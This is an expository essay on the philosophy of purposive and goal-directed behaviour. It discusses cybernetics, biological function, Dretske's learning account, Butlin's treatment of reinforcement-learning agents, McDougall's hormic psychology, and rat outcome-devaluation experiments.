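Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, kept the idea of working towards an end but did not require anything like hunger. The three, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, wanted one classification for both animals and machines. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then divided it in stages. Each row of the table below divides the "yes" group of the row above.

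| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown stone |
| Is its activity directed to a goal? | Purposeful, such as a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, such as a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological", such as an amoeba following a source | Non-feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog |
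| Does it allow for where the goal is going to be? | Predictive, such as a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive, such as the amoeba |

They used "goal" to mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. The torpedo is moving towards such a condition, which is contact with a ship. The clock was designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it is not moving towards any final condition.

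Suppose the torpedo is pointing *e* degrees away from the ship and each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error. The error after the next correction is then

*eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₙ*

If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If *k* is 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. These patients show no obvious problem at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

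Only the present error appears in the formula. The torpedo keeps no record of which turns helped, so it would steer no better if someone recovered it and fired it again. Prediction requires a little more, since a cat cannot head off a mouse without registering which way the mouse is moving. But the cat could have this information about the mouse without remembering anything from its earlier pounces.

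Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which reduces error. Yet they classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The strike is too fast for the snake to correct it on the way. Both statements can be true if seeing the frog before the strike counts as receiving a signal from the goal, but then any aimed movement involves feedback.

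### Many starting points

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two features, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the ability to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from many starting points. McShea and Babcock (2024) take these features as their starting point in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. A thrown ball pushed off course by a gust of wind does not return to its original path. A bacterium moving towards food also strays constantly, but it recovers, and it can start from anywhere in the region where the concentration of food rises. Nagel's favourite example was the governor of an engine, which damps any change in the engine's speed.

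"Persistence" here means recovery, which is less than James or Tolman meant by it. The governor recovers by making the same kind of adjustment every time, without ever having to switch methods.

McShea and Babcock explain recovery by what they call field theory, which holds that something large surrounds the goal-directed thing and guides it wherever it goes. The sound of a ship guides a torpedo, and the Milky Way helps a dung beetle roll its ball in a straight line away from its rivals. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, but a watch that receives signals from a phone can correct itself.

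This helps to explain why such systems do not need memory. If the surroundings indicate the right direction at every point, a creature does not have to remember where it went wrong. The puzzle box is different because nothing in it guides the cat towards the loop. McShea and Babcock speculate that wants are also fields, which direct what people think and do. A field of that kind might keep the cat struggling, but it would not direct the cat's clawing to the loop.

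### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if nudged, it rolls back. Its behaviour is persistent and plastic, but hardly anyone thinks the ball is trying to reach the bottom.

McShea and Babcock accept that the ball is goal directed to a small degree. The degree depends on how many levels of guidance are nested inside one another and how many such systems run side by side. The ball has only one level, a solid object in a gravitational field, while the beetle has many, including systems for steering, growth and repair. In *Elusive but everywhere*, they call a falling rock "minimally, negligibly" goal directed, and add that allowing it some goal-directedness brings the physical and life sciences closer together. In *Agency as internal control* (2024), Babcock and McShea argue that an agent needs both a goal and an internal organisation that gives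 it some control.

Counting levels measures how complicated the guidance is, but does not show that a system does anything for the sake of a result. Someone who thinks the ball has no purpose has little reason to accept that it has a very small degree of purpose.

Another reply is to exclude the ball because of where its energy comes from. Rosenblueth and colleagues could call it passive. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) defines a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", a state that a system tends to return to but can maintain only while energy flows through it. The ball needs no energy to stay at the bottom, so this definition excludes it. But a hurricane needs energy to keep its form, and so does Perry's candle flame, which regains its shape after a gust, so both seem to have goals under this definition.

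Simulated patterns raise the same difficulty. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) examines four moving patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid. The rule is "memoryless" because each cell's next value depends only on the present values around it. The researchers blocked all information from parts of the grid and ran each pattern in ten layouts, with 360 starting directions. Three of the patterns tended to turn away from the blocked regions, while the fourth broke down when it met them. The researchers suggest that the turning serves a more basic goal of preserving the pattern's form.

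Blocking small areas within the patterns themselves produced large changes of direction only after long recoveries in which the pattern had become badly distorted. This fits the idea that turning is a side effect of damage at least as well as the idea that the pattern turns in order to survive. The experiment is good evidence that recovery does not need a memory of past results, but not that recovery is enough to make behaviour purposive.

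James's test excludes the ball more convincingly. If the bowl has a dent halfway down, a ball that rolls into it will stay there, because it can't go up in order to get further down. James's frog passes the test because it can swim down to reach the air above. Tolman's kitten also passes, since it has other acts ready when one fails. But a simple torpedo that ran into a net would keep pushing towards the sound of the ship, much as the filings press against the card. The persistence view is more plausible when it requires varied effort, but it can then no longer count the torpedo and the thermostat as purposive.

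Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directedness also requires the possibility of getting things wrong. It is hard to see what would count as a mistake by the ball. The paper's main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, detect an injury indirectly, by responding to a short sequence in collagen, a protein to which they are reliably exposed when a blood vessel is damaged. A clot can form when it should not and block an artery.

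The possibility of mistakes does not require learning, and Hill and colleagues warn against making any particular mechanism part of the definition. Some birds have a genetic programme for their song and others learn it. Birds may build nests by simple rules or by using memory and learning. If philosophers required one of these mechanisms for goal-directedness, they would risk deciding in advance what biologists should find out. This is a reasonable warning to Perry, although he could reply that he was asking what would have to be true for a bird to build a nest for the sake of having it, rather than predicting how birds build nests.

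*A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests another way to exclude the torpedo, by asking where its goal came from. An outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas a living thing's most basic goal, to remain alive, comes from its own organisation. This would distinguish the kitten from the torpedo on the first day, before the kitten had learned anything.

### Taylor's objection and the empty nut

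In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues' mistakes began with their definition of behaviour. On that definition, a motionless object shows "behaviour" if other things are moving around it, as when traffic passes a parked car. This does little harm by itself, because the next stage of their classification excludes objects that are not active.

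Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purpose is too broad in a more damaging way, because it covers any active behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. A burning fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder is active, since it supplies its own energy, and it may be interpreted as directed to reaching the barrel. Only the further requirement of feedback excludes it. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was "relatively vague", but thought the concept too useful to give up.

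Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In an example from the reply, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was steering.

While the man stays on the road, a simple mechanism and a human driver may behave the same way. If he runs inside a house, the mechanism will drive at the wall, while the driver can wait outside or get out and follow him. It would be much more reasonable to attribute a purpose to a mechanism that could do all this too. The example therefore supports the idea that it does not matter what is steering, but only if the mechanism and the driver can do the same things when the first method fails.

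The feedback view has a harder time with an end that does not exist. Suppose the hickory nut is empty, and the squirrel gnaws for half an hour to get at the missing kernel. It seems to have the same purpose as a squirrel with a full nut. But if its goal is a relation to a kernel, there is no kernel for it to be related to or receive signals from.

One reply is to put the goal inside the creature, as a standard that it compares with its present state. A thermostat has a set temperature even if the house never warms up. This works well for temperature or a full stomach, but it is harder to apply to a squirrel that has never seen a kernel and so has nothing to compare the nut with. Tolman can say that the squirrel's end is whatever would remove its hunger, whether or not the nut contains it. This avoids the problem of the missing kernel, but he must then count the kitten's mouthful of paint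 as a success.

Perry's view explains very well why an experienced squirrel gnaws an empty nut, since gnawing has led it to real kernels before. It does not explain why a squirrel gnaws its first nut.

### Whether feedback meets Perry's demand

Feedback does not meet Perry's requirement that an act's result help to explain why the act occurs. As with the thermostat, the results of a torpedo's earlier movements affect its behaviour only through its present state, and do not change the rule it follows.

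Suppose a mechanic connects the torpedo's rudder the wrong way round, so that each correction adds half the error instead of removing it. An error of 10 degrees grows to 15 and then to 22.5, but the torpedo keeps turning the same way. A docile creature in its place would sooner or later turn the other way and, if that helped, keep doing it. A creature like Tolman's cat that never learns would vary its turns but would not settle on the ones that helped.

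Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected Perry's demand, as did Tolman. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposefulness, as they defined it, is independent of causality, and that the study of purpose should avoid problems about causes. Tolman did offer a causal account, but in it the cat's internal state explains its acts, and the results of those acts explain only why the cat stops.

Tolman's rejection is the bigger problem for Perry, because people say that a cat is clawing in order to get out without asking whether it will improve on later attempts. This is some evidence against Perry's analysis of the phrase. But people also say that the furnace comes on to keep the house warm, so if ordinary speech proved Tolman right, it would also prove that a thermostat behaves purposively.

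In one sense, results also explain the rule of a torpedo that works. Engineers made its rudder turn it towards the ship because they knew that turning the other way would make it miss. The torpedo has learned nothing, but its behaviour depends on what someone found out about the results of steering.

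## Whether selection or past training can stand in for learning

Natural selection set the direction in which migrating birds fly, somewhat as an engineer might have. Birds that flew south in autumn left more young than birds that stayed and froze, and the young inherited the tendency to migrate. Perry still classed such instincts as automatic, but some later philosophers thought this history was enough to give the flight a purpose, even though the bird itself has learned nothing.

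### Purposes from the past

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula for acting for the sake of a goal. An animal does *X* for the sake of *G* when:

1. *X* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *X* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second condition is close to Perry's requirement that an act's result help explain the act, but it doesn't specify how the result does this. A cat that has learned to claw the loop meets both conditions. The migrating bird seems to meet them too, since flying south tends to take it somewhere warm, and birds fly south today because it took their ancestors somewhere warm.

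In Thorndike's box Z, cats came to lick or scratch depending on which act had opened the door. Migratory instincts likewise depend on which act had the useful result. In southern South America, where warmer places lie to the north, some flycatchers evolved an instinct to fly north in autumn rather than south.

Wright explained functions similarly, saying that a thing's function is *Z* if the thing is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from its being there. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. Gas leaking from a hose may overcome everyone who comes to mend it, so the leak continues. The leak fits Wright's definition, but poisoning people is not its function.

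Ruth Millikan's account excludes the leak because the leak has no ancestors. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, holds that a thing's biological function is what its ancestors repeatedly did that helped continue the cycle of birth, development and reproduction. The philosopher Karen Neander defended a similar view, that a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for.

A thing's function depends on what it was selected for, not on what it can do now. Millikan gives the example of babies, who are rumoured to hibernate instantly in very cold water. If this response has saved enough babies for selection to fix the genes for it, then its function is to save them, however rarely a baby needs it. If the response is only a by-product of something else, it has no function, even if it would save babies just as well.

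Millikan treats purposive behaviour as a category of this kind, which makes several awkward cases easier to explain. Batchelder's squirrel gnaws its first nut because gnawing got its ancestors to kernels, so the gnawing can be purposive even though the squirrel has never reached a kernel itself. It is still purposive if the nut is empty, because an act can have a function and fail to perform it. Predators, for example, fail many times for every meal they catch. On Millikan's account, a kitten that loses its appetite by swallowing paint has not achieved its purpose, because paint never kept its ancestors alive. Tolman would have to say that the kitten had achieved it.

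Clawing a wire loop is harder to explain by selection, since no ancestor of cat 12 ever escaped that way. Millikan answers that an old mechanism can give something a new function. The imprinting mechanism in ducklings has the function of recording what the duckling's mother looks like. In a duckling whose mother is Sabatha, it has the function of recording what Sabatha looks like, and perhaps no mechanism ever had that function before. Similarly, a cat's evolved ability to learn could give clawing the loop the function of opening the door. On this view, learning can add new purposes only because selection has already given the learning mechanism a function.

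Hearts have functions too, and can perform them well or badly, but as Butlin points out, a heart is not an agent. A history of selection can therefore give part of an animal a purpose without showing that the animal does anything for a purpose.

Millikan also concedes that having a function is "causally impotent". A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, but having that function does not make it pump. Someone who says that a bird flies south to escape the winter is placing the flight in a pattern that has helped such birds survive, much as one might say that a bear is asleep because it is winter. They are not identifying a cause at work in the bird this autumn, which was more or less Perry's complaint about instinct.

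### How selection differs from learning

In *Mental Development in the Child and the Race*, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin (1906) imagined creatures that react at random. Some happen to meet beneficial stimuli more often than others, and these survive. He thought that this "amounts to the same thing" as if each survivor had learned to react only to what was good for it.

Baldwin nevertheless thought that an organism differs from a mechanical arrangement because it has a life history. A steam engine repeats one function and makes no progress. If selection worked only on whole organisms, each change in their surroundings would kill all those that did not already react in the right way. When a creature learns, selection acts on its individual reactions, so the unsuccessful ones disappear and the creature survives.

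This is a large practical advantage, but it does not show that purpose depends on learning. Fred Dretske tried to establish that dependence in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

### Dretske's argument, with a jay

Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. The next day it sees another monarch and turns away.

*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) describes Dretske's theory that behaviour is a process in which an internal state *C* causes a bodily movement *M*, rather than the movement itself. In the jay, *C* is the state its visual system enters when it sees a monarch's markings, and *M* is the turn away. Explaining why the jay turned away therefore means explaining why *C* caused *M* rather than another movement, such as a peck.

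Such a process has two kinds of cause. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets the process off. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat turn on the heating rather than the washing machine, in this case the work of the person who wired it. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, makes the same distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are its structuring causes. The second monarch triggers the jay's turn, but it does not explain why the sight of a monarch now makes the jay turn away, when the day before it led the jay to eat one.

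Dretske explains this with the idea of an indicator. One thing indicates another if, given fixed background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. If nothing else in the jay's wood looks like a monarch, *C* indicates a monarch. It did so even before the jay first got sick, when the jay still treated monarchs like any other butterfly.

After the illness, *C* makes the jay turn away, and it does so because *C* indicates monarchs. If *C* had indicated a harmless moth instead, it would not have come to control the turn. Dretske says that learning "recruits" *C*, giving it the function of indicating monarchs. *C* can then be wrong, as when the jay turns away from a harmless butterfly with the same markings. Dretske regards *C* as a simple belief. The matching desire is the bird's tendency to form such connections when they bring a certain result, here not being sick.

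Suppose a second jay has inherited the same connection and has never eaten a monarch. The same sight triggers the same turn. But this jay's genes produced the connection as the bird grew, and would have done so even if every monarch in its wood had been good to eat. So what *C* indicates in this bird's own life played no part in forming the connection.

Dretske thought that selection explains why birds with such genes exist, but not why this bird turns away. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can read music, the auditions explain why everyone in the choir can read music. They don't explain why Maria, one of its members, can, because she learned from someone who taught her.

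The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it was unclear why learning had to establish the connection when evolution or design could do it. One reply is that without the learning requirement, a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. It gives a reason to exclude the plant but no reason to think that learning is what the plant lacks.

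Ludwig found a problem even with the first jay. *C* has the function of indicating monarchs only once it already causes the jay to turn away, so that function cannot explain why *C* came to cause the turn. *C* came to cause it because *C* indicated a monarch on the day the jay was sick. This is a serious objection to Dretske's theory of belief, but a much weaker one to the claim that learning gives the turn its purpose, because that claim only requires the earlier illness to help explain the turn.

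Ludwig also objected that a belief is not tied to one kind of movement. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may do nothing, hit you or start planning your downfall. If learning recruited a state to cause one movement, it is unclear how that history explains a different movement later. Macfarlane's rats, for example, learned the maze by swimming and then waded through it. Dretske would have to say that learning recruits a state for a more flexible role, and Ludwig doubted that simple reinforcement could explain how this happens.

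### Whether selection explains what one animal is like

If selection explains why the second jay turns away, Dretske loses his main reason for treating the two birds differently. The philosopher Elliott Sober published the best-known argument that selection does not explain this in 1995, and Birch (2012) examines it in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*.

An explanation of why an individual exists does not necessarily explain its traits. Turning away from monarchs helped the jay's ancestors to reproduce, and their reproducing explains why the jay exists, but it does not follow that selection explains why the jay turns away. If it did follow, a person would have an opposable thumb because their ancestors benefited from having an appendix, since the appendix would also have helped those ancestors to reproduce. Sober compared this to ordering dessert, where his sweet tooth explains why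 the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

Sober then imagined organisms that have only one parent each. One organism of type *G* has two offspring, both *G*, while another of type *B* has none. Selection explains why the *G* organism had more offspring. But if selection had favoured *B*, the *G* organism would have had either no offspring or *G* offspring, so neither of these two offspring would have been *B*. Sober concluded that selection does not explain why they are *G*. Later writers pointed out that the argument assumes an organism could not have had a different parent.

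Neander replied that selection is cumulative. Many traits depend on several genes, and by making some of those genes common, selection makes it more likely that a later animal will have the full set. Denis Walsh, defending Sober, answered that changing the selection would still not change any particular animal's genes.

Birch accepts both Walsh's answer and the assumption about parents for the sake of argument, and attacks Sober's test, which assumes that selection explains why an organism is *G* and not *B* only if the organism would have been *B* under the opposite selection. Suppose a traveller cannot get from London to Paris because leaves have blocked the track at the London end and a drivers' strike has stopped the trains at the Paris end. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would have got him there on its own, so by Sober's test neither the leaves nor the strike explains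 why he is stuck.

Birch describes a similar case in which a moth is dark because both its parents carried the gene for dark colouring. Selection against pale moths is so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding. So if this moth's parents had carried the pale gene, the moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. By Sober's test, the parents' genes do not explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

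Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to imagine the most plausible way the moth could have been pale and then identify what would have had to be different. The parents would have needed the pale gene, and selection against pale moths would have had to be weak enough for them to breed. On this method, the parents' genes and the strength of selection both help explain why the moth is dark.

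It is also hard to see how an account that leaves out selection could explain why animals are so well suited to the places where they live. Birch imagines a chameleon that crawls out of its egg, climbs a tree and catches an insect with its tongue. Somebody could know everything about how its tongue and claws grew and still be amazed at how well they suit its surroundings.

Birch's objection to Sober's test seems right. If so, the second jay turns away partly because turning away saved its ancestors from getting sick. Dretske could still point out that the first jay learned from outcomes in its own life. That difference is real and may be a reason to say that the first bird's purpose is more its own, but it gives us little reason to say that the second bird has no purpose.

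### Learning that is over, or never happened

Suppose an injury leaves the first jay able to see, fly and recognise monarchs, but unable to learn anything new. It still turns away from them. A healthy jay may also avoid monarchs for years, because if it refuses every one after a single bad meal, it never finds out whether they are still poisonous.

Butlin considers the same question about artificial systems. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each output and adjusts itself to get more reward over time. Engineers sometimes stop the training once the system reaches a certain level of performance and use it with a fixed rule from then on. Butlin asks whether the system is still an agent after that.

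His answer depends on how the system acquired its rule. He thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, meets them. During training it receives the correct label for each picture, and its internal patterns come to cause the right labels because of what those patterns correlate with. But the labels it gives never affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing in order to make another possible.

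DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, can. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total reward it can expect to follow. It then corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action available there, and *γ* is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and the program corrects the whole error each time. When a final move wins 10 points, its estimate rises to 10. The next time the program makes the move before it, the estimate for that earlier move rises to 9, even though the move itself wins nothing. The program comes to favour the earlier move because of what it leads to.

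Butlin counts outputs that come from this kind of process as actions, even if the learning has finished. A system whose rule is fixed after training is therefore still an agent. A system that has not begun training is not yet an agent, and it becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does. Presumably he would also say that the injured jay still acts when it turns away.

Butlin does not extend this to a system that engineers train on labelled examples to copy an agent's every move. The copy behaves the same way, but the results of those moves have shaped it only through the data. In that respect it resembles the torpedo, which steers correctly because its designers knew what would happen if it didn't. He also excludes a system that works out the best route from a map its programmer supplied, because it has not learned. This exclusion is harder to accept, since such a system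 can choose a route because of where it leads.

A creature might also have no history at all. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" goes to Davidson's house and appears to recognise his friends. Davidson believed it had no thoughts and meant nothing by its words, because it had no past dealings with the things it seemed to be talking about.

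Philosophers disagree about whether Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by chance, is trying to get in when it reaches for a door handle. Butlin thinks that such a duplicate would not immediately be an agent. Millikan's account suggests the same, since it implies that a creature without ancestors has no biological functions, so even its heart would not be for pumping blood. Ludwig has the opposite intuition. If you became convinced that somebody had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons. He thinks this is especially clear in your own case. If you got up to let in some fresh air and then discovered that you were five minutes old, you would hardly withdraw that explanation.

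The case is so unlike anything people have encountered that their intuitions about it may be unreliable. But similar questions arise about ordinary animals. In the table, "learning" means learning from results.

| Case | Past learning | Learning now | Capacity to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten making its first try in a box | No | No | Yes |
| Cat 12 while its times are falling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
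| Cat 12 after its times level off | Yes | Little or none | Yes |
| Injured jay | Yes | No | No |
| New duplicate of a healthy jay | No | No | Yes |
| Bird migrating by a fixed rule | No | No | No |

Requiring an animal to still be learning would be too strict, because it would mean that cat 12 stopped acting for a purpose once it had mastered the loop.

If purposive behaviour requires only the capacity to learn, then the kitten and the duplicate can both behave purposively. This requirement also fits Perry's phrase "modifiable adjustment". But a capacity the kitten has not yet used does not explain its first try, so the requirement does not meet Perry's demand that the result explain the act.

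Past learning meets the demand, but Perry would find it hard to accept as sufficient. He held that how a mechanism arose is a separate question from how it works. The injured jay now follows a fixed rule, like a thermostat, so by that principle its turning away has become automatic. If the origin of its rule does matter, then the second jay's inherited rule also has a claim to count, because results shaped it over many generations.

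Dretske and Butlin can both consistently insist that the results must have affected this particular animal. But this implies that the jay still has its purpose after losing all ability to learn, while the kitten, which is about to learn, does not have one yet.

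## The view that learning is not enough without foresight or feeling

When the injured jay turns away from a monarch butterfly, it may expect that eating one would make it sick. Or it may expect nothing, and turn away only because its one bad meal connected those markings with that movement. For Dretske and Butlin, what matters is that past results produced the movement, which is true in both cases. William McDougall's model of purposive behaviour, in *The Hormic Psychology*, is activity we undertake for the sake of a result "which we foresee and desire to achieve". On this view, learning to turn away does not give the jay a purpose if it foresees nothing and wants nothing.

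McDougall and Stout also thought that striving involves feeling. Feeling and foresight need separate arguments, because a creature could feel frustrated without any idea of what would end its frustration, and a machine might predict the result of its next move without feeling anything.

### Striving as something felt

Stout compared an animal in the middle of a hunt to the baby in an advertisement for Pears' soap, who "won't be happy till he gets it". In his account, the animal starts with a felt tendency that only the result will satisfy, though it need not picture that result. It feels pleasure while things go well, and tends to carry on. When something delays or defeats it, it feels displeasure and tends to try another way. Feeling therefore has a role in Stout's account, because displeasure accompanies the squirrel's move from one part of the nut to another.

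He also found a modest kind of foresight in attention. A chick about to peck keeps its eye on a particular object, which lets it aim the peck. It is preparing for what comes next, and it can do so on its first peck, before it has learned anything about food.

Stout described the same process in physical terms. Something upsets the balance of an arrangement in the nervous system, and the arrangement can regain its balance only through a series of steps that lead to a certain result. He called the felt striving the counterpart of this physical process. But if the nervous system would go through those steps anyway, a squirrel that felt nothing would vary its gnawing and improve with practice just as an ordinary squirrel does. What the feeling contributes is then hard to see, beyond making the squirrel's life go better or worse.

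McDougall (1912), in *Psychology*, began with people and worked down to animals. An exile takes a job abroad and saves up to go home. We understand him best if he tells us that he constantly pictures the place, but we would still understand a man who felt only a homesickness he could not express. A dog shut up far from home keeps trying to escape and may refuse its food. A guinea pig lifted from its hole and put on the grass runs back, trying to get round or over anything in its way. McDougall thought we could understand all this behaviour because we have felt "a vague and formless unrest" ourselves.

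The analogy gets weaker for lower forms of life. If someone cuts off the leading shoot of a larch sapling, the uppermost branch slowly turns upwards and takes its place. McDougall thought this resembled purposive activity too closely to leave out, but he allowed that science might one day distinguish a lower kind of activity that resembles purpose but has no conscious direction and is "therefore not truly purposive". If the larch feels nothing, then, its persistence would not be enough to make its behaviour purposive.

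In *The Hormic Psychology* he made the bolder claim that "where there is life there is mind". This lets him include the larch. But if everything alive has some degree of mind, then feeling separates the kitten from the torpedo, but we can't use it to decide which of a kitten's movements have a purpose.

### McDougall's marks

In *An Outline of Psychology* (1923), McDougall listed the marks by which an observer can recognise purposive behaviour:

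1. The movement has a certain spontaneity.
2. It persists after the stimulus that started it has gone.
3. The creature varies the direction of its movements as it persists.
4. The movements stop once they have brought about a particular kind of change.
5. The creature prepares for the new situation that it is helping to bring about.
6. Its behaviour becomes somewhat more effective when it repeats it in similar circumstances.
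7. The whole organism takes part, as it does not in a reflex.

The sixth mark is improvement with repetition. Cat 12 improved over twenty-four visits to the box. If an experimenter wiped a kitten's memory after each escape, the kitten would never improve, though it could show the other six marks as well as any kitten on its first day.

*The Hormic Psychology* gives five facts that McDougall considered essential to purposive activity. The creature's energy flows so that the creature approaches a goal. An awareness of the present situation and of the goal, "however vague", guides the activity. Once under way, the activity tends to continue until the creature reaches the goal. It stops when the creature gets there. Progress and success are pleasant, while failure is painful or disagreeable. None of the five concerns improvement. The simplest way to reconcile this list with the marks of purpose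 is to say that improvement helps an observer to recognise purpose but is not part of what purpose is.

McDougall's account of where goals come from supports this reading. He pointed out that all members of a species seek the same few kinds of goal, such as certain foods, shelter, mates and company, before they have any experience of reaching them. Experience can greatly change how they pursue these goals. A man with an appetite chooses dishes he has enjoyed before, and someone who expects pain from one course of action looks for another way to the same end. But without the appetite, the man would take no pleasure in the dishes and would have nothing to learn. A kitten therefore already has a purpose on its first day, and so does the kitten that retains nothing from experience.

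McDougall denied that learning is sufficient for purpose, as well as that it is necessary. He considered the same process Perry had relied on, learning by Thorndike's law of effect. He called the law "a hedonism of the past" and saw nothing teleological in it, because pleasure just "stamps in" an act and makes it more likely to recur. Perry held that a cat that claws the loop because clawing used to open the door is acting for the sake of getting out. McDougall thought that if nothing more were true of the cat, it would only be showing the effects of its past, much as a worn path does.

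McDougall wanted a cause in the present that refers to the future. That cause is the creature's foreseeing, before it acts, of an event as possible and as desirable or repugnant. He was careful to say that the future event itself does not act on the creature. Jusmani (1969), in *Mcdougall's hormic theory and its influence on subsequent psychological thought*, summarises the idea as one on which effects "precede and determine their causes", which makes it sound more mysterious than it has to be.

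Jusmani also reports that McDougall thought the purpose of getting the food directs the cat's movements throughout, and that this involves some anticipation of the food, however vague. But Thorndike's cats seemed at first to struggle just to get out. McDougall could reply that they anticipated being out. It is less clear what Batchelder's squirrel, which had never seen a kernel, could anticipate when it gnawed its first nut. If an anticipation can be as vague as we like, no behaviour can count against it, and we learn nothing from the claim that the squirrel has one. McDougall needed a way to test whether an animal expects a particular result.

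### Whether unconscious purpose is a contradiction

The American psychologist Edwin Locke, best known for his research on goal setting, claimed in the title of a 1969 paper, *Purpose without Consciousness: A Contradiction*, that purpose logically requires consciousness. This is stronger than saying that all creatures with purposes happen to be conscious. If Locke is right, "unconscious purpose" is a contradiction, like "married bachelor", and no experiment with cats or torpedoes could show otherwise.

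One argument for this view is that people get the idea of purpose from knowing what it is to have a goal in mind and act to achieve it. Without a goal in mind, there is only a movement that ends somewhere, like Perry's cooling water. Anyone who drops this part of the idea and still says that the torpedo has a purpose is relying on the meaning they dropped.

But how people get an idea does not settle what it applies to. People first learned about heat by feeling it, but a stove in an empty house can still be hot. Purpose might be like heat in this respect, or more like pain, which does seem to need someone to feel it. Anyone who claims that unconscious purpose is a contradiction would have to show that purpose is like pain, and people who disagree about the torpedo will disagree about that too.

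McDougall supports this view, but in 1912 he wrote that there was abundant evidence of activities in each of us that are essentially like our conscious ones, except that we carry them on unconsciously. That is a reason to doubt that a purpose must always be conscious, even in a creature that has conscious purposes.

Consciousness is also not enough. A man may be fully aware of his hiccups, and dislike them, without hiccuping for any purpose. To hiccup for a purpose, he would have to be aware of some result and be acting to bring it about. Locke's position therefore depends mainly on foresight, which has the advantage that experimenters can test for it, at least in rats.

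### Taking the value out of a reward

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one. Or the pellets may have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that seeing the lever now triggers the press without any thought of a pellet. The rat would behave the same way during training in either case.

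Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, found a way to tell the difference, which they described in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). The method, outcome devaluation, makes a reward unwanted after training to see whether the act that earned it declines. It had three stages:

1. **Training.** Hungry rats received two kinds of pellet. Pressing the lever earned one kind, while the other arrived whatever the rat did.
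2. **Devaluation.** The experimenters made the rats ill with injections of lithium chloride after they had eaten one of the two kinds, so that they came to reject it. For one group this was the kind they had worked for. For the other it was the free kind.
3. **Test.** The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they used to earn by pressing pressed less than the rats that had developed an aversion to the free pellets. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they had eaten in the same box, so neither illness nor a general dislike of the box explains the difference.

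Leaving the pellets out of the test was essential. If pressing had still produced pellets that now disgusted the rat, the law of effect could have explained the drop in pressing, because each press would have had a bad result. But no press had ever produced a nasty pellet, because the rat became ill after eating pellets when it had no lever to press. A bare connection between lever and movement contains no record of which pellet strengthened it, so it gives the rat no reason to press less. The rat must have combined two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

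To run the same test on cat 12, one would take it away from the box and teach it to dislike its food, then shut it in again hungry and see whether it took longer to claw the loop. It might claw just as quickly, because it may want to get out whether or not there is food outside. A fair test has to devalue the outcome the animal wants.

### What more practice did

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500. He then made the pellets unwanted for some of the rats in each group and tested all the rats without reward. The rats that had gone off the pellets pressed less than those that still liked them after 100 rewarded presses, but about as much after 500.

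The rats with 500 presses had five times as many chances to learn what the lever did, yet their pressing did not depend on whether they still wanted what it produced. It had become a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers even if the animal no longer wants the outcome.

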